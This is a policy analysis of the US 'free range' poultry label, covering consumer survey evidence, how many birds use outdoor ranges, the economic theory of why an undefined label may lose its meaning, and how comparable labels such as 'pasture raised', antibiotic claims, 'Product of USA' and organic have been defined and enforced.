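Shoppers who misread a label lose money only if they pay extra for it. In *Are They Buying It?*, Spain, Freund and colleagues (2018) estimated that Americans would pay an average of $0.96 (48%) more for a pound of chicken breast and $0.79 (32%) more for eggs if the products had a trustworthy animal-welfare certification. For chicken, the estimate was $1.33 extra among people who were very concerned about farm animals, and $0.41 even among those with no concern at all.

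The paper is peer-reviewed but not independent of the earlier polling. Four of its five authors worked for the ASPCA, the fifth was Meadow of Lake Research Partners, and the data seem to come from the same 2016 survey. One strength of the design is that the invitation described the topic as food and shopping habits and did not mention animals, so it should not have attracted an unusual number of animal lovers.

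There are two reasons not to treat 48% as the premium for "free range". The question was about a certification that shoppers could trust, and a free-range label needs no farm audit. The answers were also hypothetical. Almost 70% of respondents said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for certified chicken, yet free-range birds make up less than 1% of the chickens produced in the US, according to IFIC's *Free-Range Chickens and Cage-Free Eggs*. Limited supply may explain part of that difference, but people also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do.

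Price seems to matter more for meat than for eggs. *Current Consumer Perceptions of Animal Welfare across Different Farming Sectors* describes group discussions on the island of Ireland. Most participants said they bought higher-welfare eggs, partly because the price difference was small. Fewer bought free-range or organic chicken, and participants gave the larger price difference as a reason.

People who buy free-range products have the animals in mind. *Consumer perceptions of free-range laying hen welfare* reports a survey of 6,378 people on the mailing list of a British free-range egg brand. About 74% said they bought the eggs because the hens were "happier" and 69% because they were "healthier", while 58% thought the eggs tasted better, the only one of these three benefits that buyers can check for themselves. A brand's own customers don't represent shoppers in general, but they are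 the people who pay the premium.

Producers with weaker labels could still collect the premium that Spain and colleagues measured. In the ASPCA survey, 47% of people believed that an independent inspector verifies the welfare of animals on most farms. Shoppers who believe this may pay as much for a product whose label nobody has checked on the farm as they would for a certified one. These surveys did not collect the sales data needed to measure how often that happens.

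### How many birds go outside

Birds with access to the outside may never use it. The American Pastured Poultry Producers Association, whose members compete with free-range farms, told FSIS that chickens keep to their own group and their own part of the barn, and that many will not cross it to reach a small door.

*Ranging Behaviour of Commercial Free-Range Broiler Chickens 1* (Taylor, Hemsworth and colleagues, 2017) used electronic tags to track when 1,200 meat chickens in four flocks on one commercial farm went outside. More of the birds went out in summer than in winter, and those that went out in winter did so less often and for less time each day. The companion paper, *Ranging Behaviour of Commercial Free-Range Broiler Chickens 2* (Taylor, Hemsworth and colleagues, 2017), noted that earlier studies had found low use of the range, with some chickens never going out when they could.

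The seasonal difference matters more for a meat chicken than for a laying hen. The meat chicken has only about four weeks in which it can go outside, and if those fall in January, it will not live until warmer weather. Two packs of chicken from the same farm, with the same label, may therefore come from birds that spent quite different amounts of time outdoors.

There are more studies of laying hens. *Individual Ranging Behaviour Patterns in Commercial Free-Range Layers* summarises earlier headcounts, which generally suggested that less than half of a flock used the range. That figure is best read as the share outside at a given moment, and the share that ever goes out could be considerably higher. If 30 hens out of 100 are outside at noon and a different 30 are outside at four o'clock, each count gives 30%, although 60 hens have been out that day. Tags avoid this problem because they identify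 each bird.

When few birds go outside, their lives are even further from what 65% of Americans believed, which was that a free-range animal spent most of its time in a pasture. The label is still not false, and low use does not prove that a farm is at fault, since some hens and chickens apparently prefer to stay in. Better doors and more cover might bring more birds out, but a farm that provides them gets the same "free range" label as one that doesn't.

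### Is there evidence of drift?

None of this research measures the practices behind the label at two dates, so it cannot show whether they have drifted. The Animal Welfare Institute's review covers a single period, and even that is slightly imprecise because the paperwork comes from different years. Diestel's Step 1 certificates, for example, had expired in July 2013. The institute's 2023 review covered other claims. The Taylor group compared two seasons on one farm, which provides some evidence about the effects of weather but doesn't establish a trend.

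The surveys do not show a trend in expectations either. Harris asked in 2015 what "free range" should mean, Lake Research asked in 2016 what it does mean, and Perdue's surveys in 2020 and 2021 were about "pasture raised", so any difference between the results could come from the wording. In the ASPCA survey, 74% of people said they paid more attention to labels about how animals were raised than they had five years earlier, but their answers relied on memory and were about attention to labels, not expectations of them.

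A fairly simple study could fill part of the gap by requesting the current FSIS files for the same 23 brands and comparing them with the institute's table, checking whether Pitman's chickens still go out at three weeks and whether its turkeys still have eight square feet each. This would track only what producers promise, so the certifiers' audit reports would be better evidence if the certifiers were willing to release them. The researcher would also need to count new brands separately, because if cheaper producers had adopted the label since 2015, the average free-range bird would be worse off even if every farm in the 2015 files had kept its promises.

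## Why would an undefined label lose its meaning?

We have no measurements of what free-range farms did at two different dates, so any expectation that the label would lose its meaning has to rest on economic theory. Economists have reached two opposing results: good producers may give up because buyers cannot recognise them, or they may prove how good they are, which forces everyone else to follow. Which happens depends mainly on whether anyone can check what the sellers say.

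### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can destroy a market. Owners know how good their cars are, while buyers know only the average. Suppose cars range evenly from those worth nothing to their owners to those worth $2, and a buyer values any car at one and a half times what its owner does, so both sides could gain from a sale. At a price of $1, only owners whose cars are worth $1 or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $0.50 to their owners and $0.75 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1. If the price drops to $0.75, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars and the average falls again. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so none are sold.

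Chicken producers choose the quality of their product, unlike the car owners in this model, but Akerlof's argument also covers them. He wrote that where buyers judge products by an average, the returns for good quality "accrue mainly to the entire group" of sellers. A farm that plants trees on its range pays for all of them itself, but by slightly improving the average free-range chicken, it helps every producer using the label.

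Akerlof was partly concerned with dishonest sellers, who cheat buyers and also drive honest sellers out of business. Producers don't have to lie to use the label "free range", since one small door may be enough to meet the official standard, but they drive better farms out of business in the same way.

A used-car buyer eventually finds out what the car is like, but someone who buys free-range chicken can't tell how the bird was raised, even after eating it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before they pay, and learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Free-range chicken belongs to a third category, credence goods, which Darby and Karni added in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Their typical example was repair services, according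 to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A driver can tell that a car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part.

Evidence about cheating mechanics is only a rough guide to labels, though. Car owners rely on the mechanic to tell them what the car needs, whereas shoppers know what kind of chicken they want but can't tell whether it is in the pack.

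### Why good producers might disclose anyway

A producer with a good outdoor range could tell shoppers about it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that under certain conditions every seller would disclose the quality of its product, even a monopolist who will never deal with the same customer again.

His example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller gives no number, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best by stating the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman whose report can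 be vague but never false. The salesman discloses everything because the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out.

Economists call this unravelling. The best seller discloses first, then the second best has a reason to disclose to stand out from the rest, and so on down to the worst. If this worked for poultry, shoppers would take "free range" without details to mean the least outdoor access that FSIS would accept, and farms that offered more would print the details. In the surveys, shoppers instead assumed the label meant more than it does.

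Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the unravelling result, many of them strong. They include costless disclosure, a single dimension of quality, and buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence. Grossman and Milgrom also assume that buyers can rely on what sellers say, and this assumption is the biggest problem for a free-range label. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Free range" is somewhat vague too. Even a precise claim, such as 5 square feet of range per bird, is no use to a shopper who cannot visit the farm or rely on someone who has.

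Grossman found that when sellers cannot make checkable statements, the lemons problem returns unless they can offer a warranty. A warranty works if poor quality eventually causes something that both sides can see, such as a car breaking down. The maker of a bad car expects to pay out more often, so buyers can learn something about a car's quality from its maker's willingness to offer full cover. A chicken that never went outdoors cooks like any other, so a producer has no such event to tie a refund to.

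Unravelling also requires a common scale for ranking quality. Boxes can be ranked by the number of apples, but farms differ in door size, space, plant cover and the number of weeks outdoors. One producer may have a large bare yard and another a small wooded one, and both can call theirs the better range. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2010), in *Label Confusion*, studied a related problem, in which shoppers see a label but don't know how demanding its standard is. In a simple case where all levels of quality and all standards are equally likely, a label with a known standard halves the expected squared error in shoppers' estimates of quality, while one with an unknown standard reduces it by only a third.

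More labels make this worse. If shoppers can't tell which standards are hard, they can conclude only that a labeled product met the easiest one. Even for a single familiar label, the share of products that qualify can vary a lot. Harbaugh and colleagues cite a newspaper report that 11% of light fixtures qualified for the US government's Energy Star label, compared with 89% of televisions.

Sellers often stay silent when disclosure wouldn't flatter them. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants usually didn't disclose their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to, and that highly ranked hospitals advertise their rankings while average ones don't. Silence would be a poor strategy if customers assumed the worst, but shoppers who have never thought about the size of the door won't notice that the package doesn't mention it. Grossman, who was generally sceptical of disclosure laws, conceded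 that they appear to help when a consumer "literally has no idea of what to ask".

Limited space on the package also matters. Milgrom modelled a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A pack labelled "free range" on the front, with no mention of how many birds went outside, fits that result well.

However, some vagueness may be worth keeping. Lee (2022), in *Misleading Labeling and Product Quality*, points out that a package either carries a term or doesn't, while quality varies by degree. If only foods with no pesticide at all could be called "natural", hardly any would qualify, and shoppers couldn't distinguish among the rest. A useful term has to cover products of somewhat different quality, but "free range" is a problem because it covers products of too low a quality.

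### A worked example

The prices in this example are invented. Giving chickens a range they use adds $1.50 to the cost of each bird. Fitting a small door that few birds use adds $0.10. Shoppers would pay $2.00 extra for a bird that really ranged and nothing extra for one that only had a door. Both kinds of producer can print "free range", and shoppers cannot tell their birds apart, so both get the same premium.

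| What shoppers believe | Premium per bird | Door producer's gain | Genuine producer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the labelled birds ranged, which is true | $1.00 | $0.90 | −$0.50 |
| Every labelled bird ranged | $2.00 | $1.90 | $0.50 |

If shoppers know that only half of the labelled birds ranged, they will pay half of the $2.00 premium. The genuine producer then loses $0.50 a bird and leaves the market or fits a small door instead. The share of birds that range falls, and the premium falls with it. A genuine producer can cover its costs only if at least 75% of labelled birds range, because 75% of $2.00 is $1.50. Knowing the average doesn't let shoppers keep genuine producers in business, because they still can't tell which birds ranged.

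If shoppers believe every label, the genuine producer makes $0.50 a bird and can stay in business. But it could make $1.40 more a bird by closing its range and fitting a door. The advantage is $1.40 in both cases because it is the difference in cost.

But the $1.90 gain might not last. *Asymmetric Information* gives the example of an insect repellent that buyers believe is effective but is too weak to work. Rival sellers compete the price down until the fraud earns them nothing, though buyers still pay for something worthless. Similarly, door producers could undercut each other until their premium was only $0.10. The genuine producer, who needs a premium of $1.50, would then have to leave even though shoppers trusted the label completely.

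Suppose the official definition requires real ranging, and an inspector has a 10% chance of catching a producer who provides only a door. The expected fine is then 10% of the full fine, so it exceeds the $1.40 advantage only if the full fine is more than $14 a bird, seven times the highest premium. The full fine would have to exceed $2.80 if the chance of detection were 50%, and $140 if it were 1%.

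Having to refund the price premium would not come close to removing the door producer's advantage. In Lee's model of US labelling lawsuits, a seller who loses has to refund the premium and bears some legal and reputational costs. With a $2.00 refund and a 10% chance of getting caught, the door producer would pay an average of $0.20 a bird. That would reduce its advantage from $1.40 to $1.20 before the other costs.

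A definition and inspections are of little use without each other. If the definition allows the small door, inspectors could visit every farm every week and find nothing to fine. No fine is large enough to deter producers if the definition requires real ranging but nobody visits, because the chance of detection is zero. A slightly stricter definition, such as one requiring a larger door that costs $0.30, would also just move producers to the new cheapest option, unless the larger door led more birds to go out.

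### What can support a label without the law

Many sellers stay honest because they want customers to buy again. Klein and Leffler (1981) modelled this in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises their model as one in which sellers expect future prices above their costs and keep quality high to protect those profits. This works well for wine, because a customer who dislikes a bottle can switch. But a customer who likes the taste of a free-range chicken will buy it again whether or not the bird went outside.

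The prospect of future profits can still deter producers from cheating on a credence attribute if someone occasionally exposes the truth. The genuine producer earns $0.50 a bird from trusting shoppers, but could save $1.40 a bird by raising one flock with only a small door. If the chance of exposure is 10% and exposure would end the premium for good, cheating loses money on average only if the producer stands to lose more than $14 in later profit for each bird. That is the profit from 28 later flocks, or nearly four years of business at seven weeks per flock. An established company might plan that far ahead, but one close to bankruptcy probably wouldn't.

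Akerlof pointed out that a brand name lets shoppers punish the company that sold them a bad product. This matters especially for a shared term like "free range", because honest farms also lose sales when a scandal leads people to distrust the term. If people instead distrust a brand, the loss falls on the company responsible. For a credence attribute, which shoppers can't verify even after buying, this works only if outsiders can find out what the company did and shoppers remember its name.

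Retailers can check a label more easily than shoppers can, because a supermarket buys thousands of birds from the same supplier and can demand an audit or send its own staff. Harbaugh and colleagues regard uncertainty about standards as mainly a problem in consumer markets, because businesses that buy materials have strong incentives to find out exactly what a standard means. Akerlof noted that restaurant chains reassure travellers who don't know the local places. But a retailer also earns money from the free-range premium, so it will look closely only if it fears a scandal or markets itself on high standards, and a shopper may not know how closely it looked.

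Rivals often know what their competitors do and can gain by exposing them. In its petition on "pasture raised", for example, Perdue tried to stop companies with less costly practices from using the same words. This works best if the rival's own practice is clearly better and someone can verify this. When most companies do much the same, they may all prefer to stay silent. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were reluctant to disclose long-term harms, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the information would have reduced demand for all of them.

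Watchdogs have no sales to protect. Dranove and Jin describe how the campaigner Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* damaged an established car, the Chevrolet Corvair, and how good reviews in Consumer Reports helped Japanese carmakers enter the American market. A magazine can buy a car and test it, but a free-range chicken from the shop carries little evidence of how it was raised. A poultry watchdog therefore needs access to farms, or to records like those the Animal Welfare Institute had to sue for.

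Some sellers also dislike lying. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, found that such sellers make trade more likely only if a "traceability" condition also holds. Even a producer who dislikes lying can add a small door to the poultry house and call the birds free-range, if that meets the definition.

### When to expect drift

Drift is likely in any market where all of these conditions hold:

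- Sellers earn more with the label than without it.
- A cheaper practice can carry the same label, because the definition allows it or nobody enforces the definition.
- Buyers cannot tell the cheaper practice from the better one, even after using the product.
- The chance of exposure, multiplied by what exposure would cost the seller, is less than the saving.
- At least some sellers now do more than the cheapest practice that could carry the label.

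A label can drift only if practice starts out better than the minimum it permits. If every farm had fitted the smallest permitted door from the beginning, the label could have misled shoppers for decades without any drift.

A single seller can also cut costs behind its own label, so competition between sellers who share a term is not on the list. But sharing a term makes its meaning drift faster. It can force good sellers out, and it spreads the blame for any scandal across everyone who uses the term.

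"Free range" probably meets all five conditions. The evidence is weakest for the first, because the estimates of what shoppers would pay come from hypothetical questions about certified chicken. The 2015 files support the last, since they describe suppliers who gave their birds more than FSIS required. Even so, the label could lose its meaning slowly. A farm that already owns fenced pasture has paid much of the extra cost, so it would save less by closing the range than a new farm would save by never building one. Most of the change would then come from new producers, and a survey of long-established farms could miss it.

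### Evidence from other markets

Rasch and Waibel (2015) tested part of this reasoning on German garages, using data from a motoring association's regular reliability checks. Garages had more incentive to overcharge if they had little concern for their reputation or were in serious financial trouble. This fits the condition about exposure, because a firm that may not survive has few future profits to lose. But stronger competition reduced the incentive to overcharge, whereas in the poultry example competition drives out the better farm. The results probably differ because drivers can compare garages' prices and ask for a second opinion, while shoppers comparing two packs of free-range chicken see the same label on both.

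The term "natural" on American food is a closer comparison, since the Food and Drug Administration has declined to define it formally. According to market data that Lee cites, 30.4% of new food products carried the claim in 2009, but only 22.1% did in the first half of 2013. For drinks, the share fell from 45.5% to 34%. Lee attributes the decline to lawsuits. Between 2011 and 2013, there were at least 100 over claims such as "natural" and "locally grown". If courts punish every seller whose product is worse than a reasonable buyer expects, the sellers with the worst products drop the term, buyers expect more of those who remain, and the next worst have to drop it too. This failure differs from drift because the term becomes stricter until almost nobody can use it.

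The same figures could mean that shoppers had stopped paying extra for an overused term, so companies had less reason to print it. They measure how often companies used the claim, not what was in the food, so they don't show which explanation is right.

PepsiCo's snack business, Frito-Lay, did improve its products under this loosely defined term. Lee reports that it reformulated more than 60 products to make its chips more natural. It removed about three dozen artificial ingredients and tried more than 300 versions of its barbecue chips before one tasted like the original. Two of the conditions for drift were weaker here than for chicken. Shoppers could read the ingredients on the bag, and lawyers were ready to sue. PepsiCo itself paid $9 million to settle a case over its potato chips.

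## What happened when similar claims were defined, tested or certified?

Some American meat labels have looser rules than "free range" and others have tighter ones, so their records give some idea of what a better definition or a better check would achieve. These comparisons are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, because nobody assigned the rules at random and the claims concern different products. Outsiders have also tested some claims much more thoroughly than others, so a claim may have a clean record only because nobody has tested it.

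### "Humanely raised"

A company that sells "humanely raised" chicken can write its own definition and print it on the pack or post it online. FSIS's 2024 guideline shows companies how with mock-up labels. One, for frozen chicken breasts, explains "humanely raised" as "fed all vegetarian diet with no animal by products", according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Comments on FSIS Guideline on Substantiating Animal-Raising or Environment-Related Labeling Claims* (2024).

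The institute points out that this definition leaves out beak trimming, fast-growing breeds, transport and slaughter. Chickens are omnivores, so a vegetarian diet may not be good for them. The ASPCA called the example "troubling". FSIS staff might ask a real applicant for more, but the guideline sets no minimum for what a definition must cover.

The duty to explain the claim helps shoppers who read the explanation, because they learn that "humanely raised" refers only to feed. Shoppers looking at "free range" chicken get no such explanation. But the required explanation can be printed away from the claim and linked to it by an asterisk, or the pack can give only a web address. The explanation may also be unclear. In 2020 comments attached to its *Support for Perdue Farms LLC Petition (#23-03)* (2023), the Animal Welfare Institute reported that it had examined dozens of label definitions over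 five years and could not work out what a significant number of them meant.

The institute also reviewed FSIS's approval files for 97 claims, mostly "humanely raised" and similar terms, and published the results in 2023. FSIS could not produce an application for 48 of them. Another six had applications with no relevant evidence, and 28 had evidence that the institute considered insufficient. In total, 82 claims, or 85%, lacked adequate support. A March 2023 letter to USDA, posted on Senator Blumenthal's website, cited the review.

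The 85% combines several kinds of failure. As with the missing free-range files, FSIS may have lost the 48 applications, or the companies may never have applied. The verdict on the 28 depends on the judgement of the institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. Of the 49 claims with an application, 34 (69%) fell short by the institute's standard, including six (12%) with no relevant evidence. The institute also chose which claims to request, so these figures may not hold for the whole market.

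Records were missing for about half of these claims, compared with 19% of the products in the institute's free-range review. This could mean companies take less care over a claim they define themselves, but the two reviews covered different brands and years.

When FSIS declined to codify animal-raising claims, it gave "humanely raised" as an example of a term whose meaning had changed among producers and consumers. The institute replied with four of its own surveys, conducted between 2013 and 2021. In each, at least 80% of consumers thought the term should appear only on products from farms that exceed the industry's minimum standards. Repeated surveys like these are rare in this field. They are evidence against FSIS's example but don't disprove it, because people could keep wanting better-than-minimum care while changing their minds about what good care involves.

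The institute had asked FSIS in 2014 to require independent certification for such claims. FSIS refused in 2019, saying that many small companies could not afford certification. In 2024 FSIS reported that it was looking into cheaper certification programmes, which suggests that it no longer considers cost a sufficient reason to refuse.

### "Pasture raised"

Before August 2024, FSIS treated "pasture raised" as a synonym for "free range", so a chicken could carry the label without ever standing on grass. Perdue petitioned for a separate definition in March 2023. In August 2024, FSIS adopted nearly the wording Perdue had proposed, under which animals spend most of their lives on land mostly covered with rooted plants. FSIS's *Petition Submitted by Perdue Farms, LLC* (2023) lists the petition as partially granted, presumably because Perdue had asked for a regulation and got guidance.

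The Animal Welfare Institute had waited more than eight years for an answer on "free range" and did not get the definition it asked for. Being a large chicken producer may have helped Perdue, but Perdue also asked for less. Its definition had two conditions, while the institute's had five and included figures for space.

According to its petition, Perdue Foods already met the standard it proposed, and one of its brands moves its birds to fresh pasture every day. *Perdue Farms wins 'pasture-raised' chicken label petition* (Doughman, 2024) also notes that the company's production fits the new guideline.

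Self-interest doesn't make the definition a bad one, and small farms with real pasture benefit from it too. The American Pastured Poultry Producers Association welcomed the change, but Vital Farms (2023), which sells eggs, had asked FSIS to deny the petition.

FSIS requires producers to document continuous outdoor access for "free range", but only "strongly encourages" them to document time on pasture for the newly defined "pasture raised". Producers must still send general paperwork on how they raise their animals. FSIS staff can refuse any misleading claim, so they could reject a "pasture raised" label if that paperwork described a dirt yard. But they might approve an application with little detail about the ground. The institute reasonably asks why FSIS wrote a definition without requiring evidence that producers meet it.

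### "Raised without antibiotics"

The claim "raised without antibiotics" is clearly defined. Under the guideline, producers may not give the animals antibiotics in feed, in water or by injection at any point. The ban includes ionophores, a group of drugs that FSIS counts as antibiotics. Poultry companies must also state in a signed letter whether they used antibiotics on the eggs before hatching. But FSIS checked these requirements mainly by reading documents.

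A 2022 study in *Science* gave reason to doubt those documents. The researchers tested for 17 common antibiotics in urine from cattle intended for a "No Antibiotics Ever" programme. A reference laboratory rechecked 26 of the samples that tested positive and confirmed drug residues in 24.

The study's best-known figure is 15%, but summaries differ on what it measures. According to FSIS, 15% of the feedlots sampled had at least one positive result. The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future reports that 15% of the cattle slaughtered at the facility came from a feedlot with at least one positive animal. Neither version means that 15% of the cattle tested positive, because one positive animal was enough to flag its whole feedlot.

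The government then tested cattle livers and kidneys itself. In its September 2024 notice, FSIS reported a sample of 189 cattle from 79 slaughterhouses in 34 states, slightly fewer than the 196 cattle and 84 slaughterhouses USDA had announced. The tests found antibiotic residues in 37 animals, or 20%, using a laboratory method that could detect most of the drugs it covered at one part per billion.

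Those 37 animals came from 27 of the 79 slaughterhouses and had residues of ten different drugs, so a single careless supplier can't explain the result. But the sampling was exploratory, with only two or three animals from the average slaughterhouse, so the true national rate could be well above or below 20%. A residue also doesn't prove that anyone lied, since workers may have mixed up animals or feed. The test could also miss broken promises, because an animal treated early in life might have no residue left by slaughter.

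FSIS responded mildly. It wrote to the plants with positive results, saying that they might have produced misbranded products and recommending that they prevent it from happening again. It also changed the guideline to "strongly encourage" companies to test their animals or use a certifier that does. It did not make testing compulsory, but said it might take samples in future that could support enforcement. The Animal Welfare Institute called the response "egregiously inadequate" and complained that FSIS had not penalised any of the plants.

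The institute has a good case. The government sent letters to the 27 plants that failed testing but fined none of them, so the expected fine for a false label stayed at zero. Because the notice doesn't name the plants, shoppers can't avoid their products.

The antibiotic claim should be much easier to police than "free range", because a laboratory can check it after slaughter, whereas no laboratory test can show how large a chicken's yard was. If a fifth of the animals failed even under a clear, testable definition, a clearer definition of "free range" would probably not be enough without farm visits.

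FSIS has been firmer about another drug claim. The Food and Drug Administration has not approved any hormones for use in poultry, so "no added hormones" is true of every chicken sold lawfully and doesn't distinguish one brand from another. FSIS allows the claim only if the label prominently states that federal regulations don't permit hormones in poultry. The agency can therefore require a plain disclosure next to a flattering claim when it thinks the claim alone would mislead shoppers.

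### "Product of USA"

A company could once import meat, repackage it in an American plant and sell it as "Product of USA". Producers and allied groups argued in two petitions, filed in 2018 and 2019, that this misled shoppers. FSIS agreed in March 2020 that its policy might be causing confusion and decided to write a regulation.

The agency paid for a survey of 4,834 people who buy beef or pork. *Analyzing Consumers' Value of "Product of USA" Labeling Claims* (Cates, Wood and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 16% knew what the label required, while 63% chose a wrong meaning and 21% said they did not know. The most common mistake was to believe that every stage of production had to take place in the US. In the survey, 47% believed this, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *USDA Finalizes Voluntary Product of USA Rule*.

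The researchers also asked people to choose between products at different prices. Respondents would pay $1.15 more for a pound of ground beef, and $3.67 more for a pound of steak, if the animal had been born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the US than if only the processing had taken place there. As with certified chicken, these choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the misunderstanding could cost shoppers money.

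In another part of the survey, respondents looked at a mock-up package for 20 seconds and then listed what they remembered. About a third recalled "Product of USA" when it appeared with a flag, but only about a tenth did when it was plain text in a list of claims. This matters for any rule that relies on small print, because shoppers are unlikely to remember a definition of "humanely raised" after an asterisk any better than respondents remembered the plain text.

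In March 2024, FSIS (2024) published a final rule that limits the labels "Product of USA" and "Made in the USA" to products from animals born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. A product that meets only part of this test can carry a narrower claim, such as "Sliced and Packaged in Oklahoma". The rule took effect in May 2024, and companies had to comply from 1 January 2026.

Companies can use these labels without sending them to FSIS first. They keep records, which they should be ready to produce within 24 hours of a request, according to Reed Smith's *Where's the beef from*. "Free range" labels need advance approval, but the standard is much looser. FSIS can apparently do without advance review when the rule is precise, although it is too early to tell how well companies are complying.

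### Why did FSIS codify one claim and not the other?

Five months after publishing the "Product of USA" rule, FSIS refused to codify "free range", mainly because farming practices and consumer expectations keep changing. The best argument for treating the claims differently is that origin is simpler. Whether an animal was born in the US is a yes-or-no question that will mean the same in 20 years. Outdoor access involves doors, space, plants and time, and reasonable people disagree about how much of each is enough.

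Even so, the origin claim has needed a lot of interpretation. The Federal Register's *Voluntary Labeling of Products With "Product of USA" and Similar Statements* contains FSIS's answers to questions that companies had raised by December 2025. The soy sauce in an American sausage has to be American, but the soybeans in the sauce don't. A sausage casing from an American animal can go abroad for cleaning and come back. "Raised" means from birth to slaughter, and a company that kept an animal in the US for less time has to state the period, as in "raised for at least 30 days in the USA".

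FSIS dealt with all of this by putting the main definition in a regulation and the details in guidance, which it can easily revise. It could do the same for "free range" by requiring usable outdoor space in a regulation and covering doors and plants in guidance. This would address much of its concern about keeping codified definitions up to date.

The limits of FSIS's authority can't explain the difference. The agency does not regulate farms, where animals are born and raised, but it accepts records as proof of both for the "Product of USA" label.

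The strength of public demand can't explain why FSIS treated origin and "free range" claims differently either. FSIS received 2,593 comments on the first origin petition and 111 on the second, compared with more than 9,000 when it asked about "free range". Consumers also seem to misunderstand "free range" at least as much. In the ASPCA's poll, 65% of respondents wrongly believed that a free-range animal had spent most of its time in a pasture, while 47% misunderstood the origin claim in the survey on that label. The main difference is that FSIS commissioned its own survey on origin, while its evidence on "free range" came from campaigners. It could have commissioned a similar survey on "free range" but instead asked for public comments.

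Political support probably mattered a great deal. In July 2021, President Biden called for a rule on "Product of USA" in an executive order on competition, and members of both houses of Congress introduced bills on beef labels that August. Cattle producers also shared a competitor, imported meat. They disagreed on some points, and the National Cattlemen's Beef Association preferred a "Processed in the USA" label, but a stricter origin rule puts few American ranchers at a disadvantage. A stricter definition of "free range", by contrast, would favor American farms with large yards over those with small ones. These facts don't prove why FSIS acted as it did, but its stated reasons alone don't account for the difference.

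In the origin rule, the agency set out to "align the meaning of those claims with consumers' understanding", but for "free range" it treated consumers' understanding as too changeable to write down. It is also inconsistent about pictures. An American flag on a pack now counts as an origin claim, so a company can print it on its own only if every step from the animal's birth to processing took place in the US. Otherwise, the company has to state beside the flag which steps did. Yet FSIS's policy, as quoted by the Animal Welfare Institute, is that photos and graphics on packaging "are not considered labeling claims", so a company can print a picture of hens on grass without it counting as a claim about how they were raised.

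### "Organic"

Organic poultry is defined in regulations and independently certified, but people still argued for years about whether the birds went outside. The regulations required outdoor access, but USDA let some large egg producers meet that requirement with enclosed porches attached to the hen house. Common Dreams' *Fighting Among Corporate Organic Factions Places Organic Animal Welfare in Limbo* (2017), a campaigners' press release, called this a "loophole".

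A certifier could visit such a farm, find that the porch met USDA's interpretation of the rules, and correctly approve it. The auditing worked, but the definition was too weak. The farm is much like a free-range farm with one small door, except that the organic farmer has also paid for an inspection.

USDA finalised a stricter rule in January 2017, after ten years of input from experts and others, according to the Center for Food Safety's *USDA Proposes to Reinstate Organic Animal Welfare Standards Gutted by Trump Administration*. The new administration delayed it within weeks. Objectors had warned of expensive changes to land and buildings, higher egg prices, disease and more bird deaths. When USDA (2017) delayed the rule again that November, it said it needed to reconsider the costs and benefits, and whether it had the legal authority to issue the rule. It then announced that it would withdraw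 the rule. Jerome, in *USDA to Rescind Organic Livestock and Poultry Rules*, quotes the National Farmers Union calling this "a very disappointing decision" for both farmers and consumers. USDA withdrew the rule in 2018.

USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Organic Livestock and Poultry Standards* (2023) brought the requirements back under the next administration. According to USDA's *OLPS Fact Sheet*, poultry must now have outdoor access all year, with only temporary confinement in limited situations, and porches don't count as outdoor space. The rule also covers the size of exits, the number of birds in the outdoor area, and the area's soil and vegetation. The Animal Welfare Institute had wanted FSIS to cover much the same subjects for "free range". One part of USDA wrote a detailed standard for outdoor access, while another told the institute that codifying such claims would be impractical.

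Most of the rule applied from January 2025, but USDA is still phasing in the outdoor requirements. Poultry farms certified before 2 January 2025 have until 2 January 2029 to meet the exit requirements, and organic meat-chicken farms have the same deadline for outdoor space and vegetation. Until then, two packs of organic chicken with the same seal may come from farms under different rules. The 2029 deadline falls 12 years after the first version of the rule.

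The rule may not last that long. A USDA spokesperson told the trade publication Agri-Pulse that the department was reviewing it under an executive order from President Trump on burdensome regulations and had not decided whether to change it (*Organic sector pushes USDA to keep animal welfare rule intact*). USDA's page on the rule still listed the 2029 deadlines in July 2026. Codified definitions are not necessarily permanent, since a new administration can delay or withdraw them.

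### Free-range eggs in the US

FSIS does not approve labels for shell eggs, but their outdoor claims were largely consistent when the Animal Welfare Institute reviewed them for its 2020 comments. Of the six major companies that sold both free-range and pasture-raised eggs, five defined "free range" as at least 2 square feet of outdoor space per hen, and all six defined "pasture raised" as at least 108 square feet.

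The institute concluded from this that FSIS's approval process "promotes inconsistency" in meat labels. That goes too far, because eggs and meat differ in many other ways. Six companies are unlikely to have arrived at 108 square feet independently, so they were probably following a common private standard. A private standard can evidently give a term a fairly stable meaning without a government definition, at least among large brands, but the figure it sets can be low. Two square feet is less than half the space that the institute had proposed for free-range chickens in 2016.

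The institute's figures have changed too. In its 2023 letter, it supported 20 square feet per bird, four times its 2016 figure for chickens, but only 25% plant cover. Either version would have been stricter than a standard with no number. FSIS could fairly cite the change in figures as evidence that a codified number might soon look outdated, but seven years is long enough to review a regulation.

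### Free range in Europe and Australia

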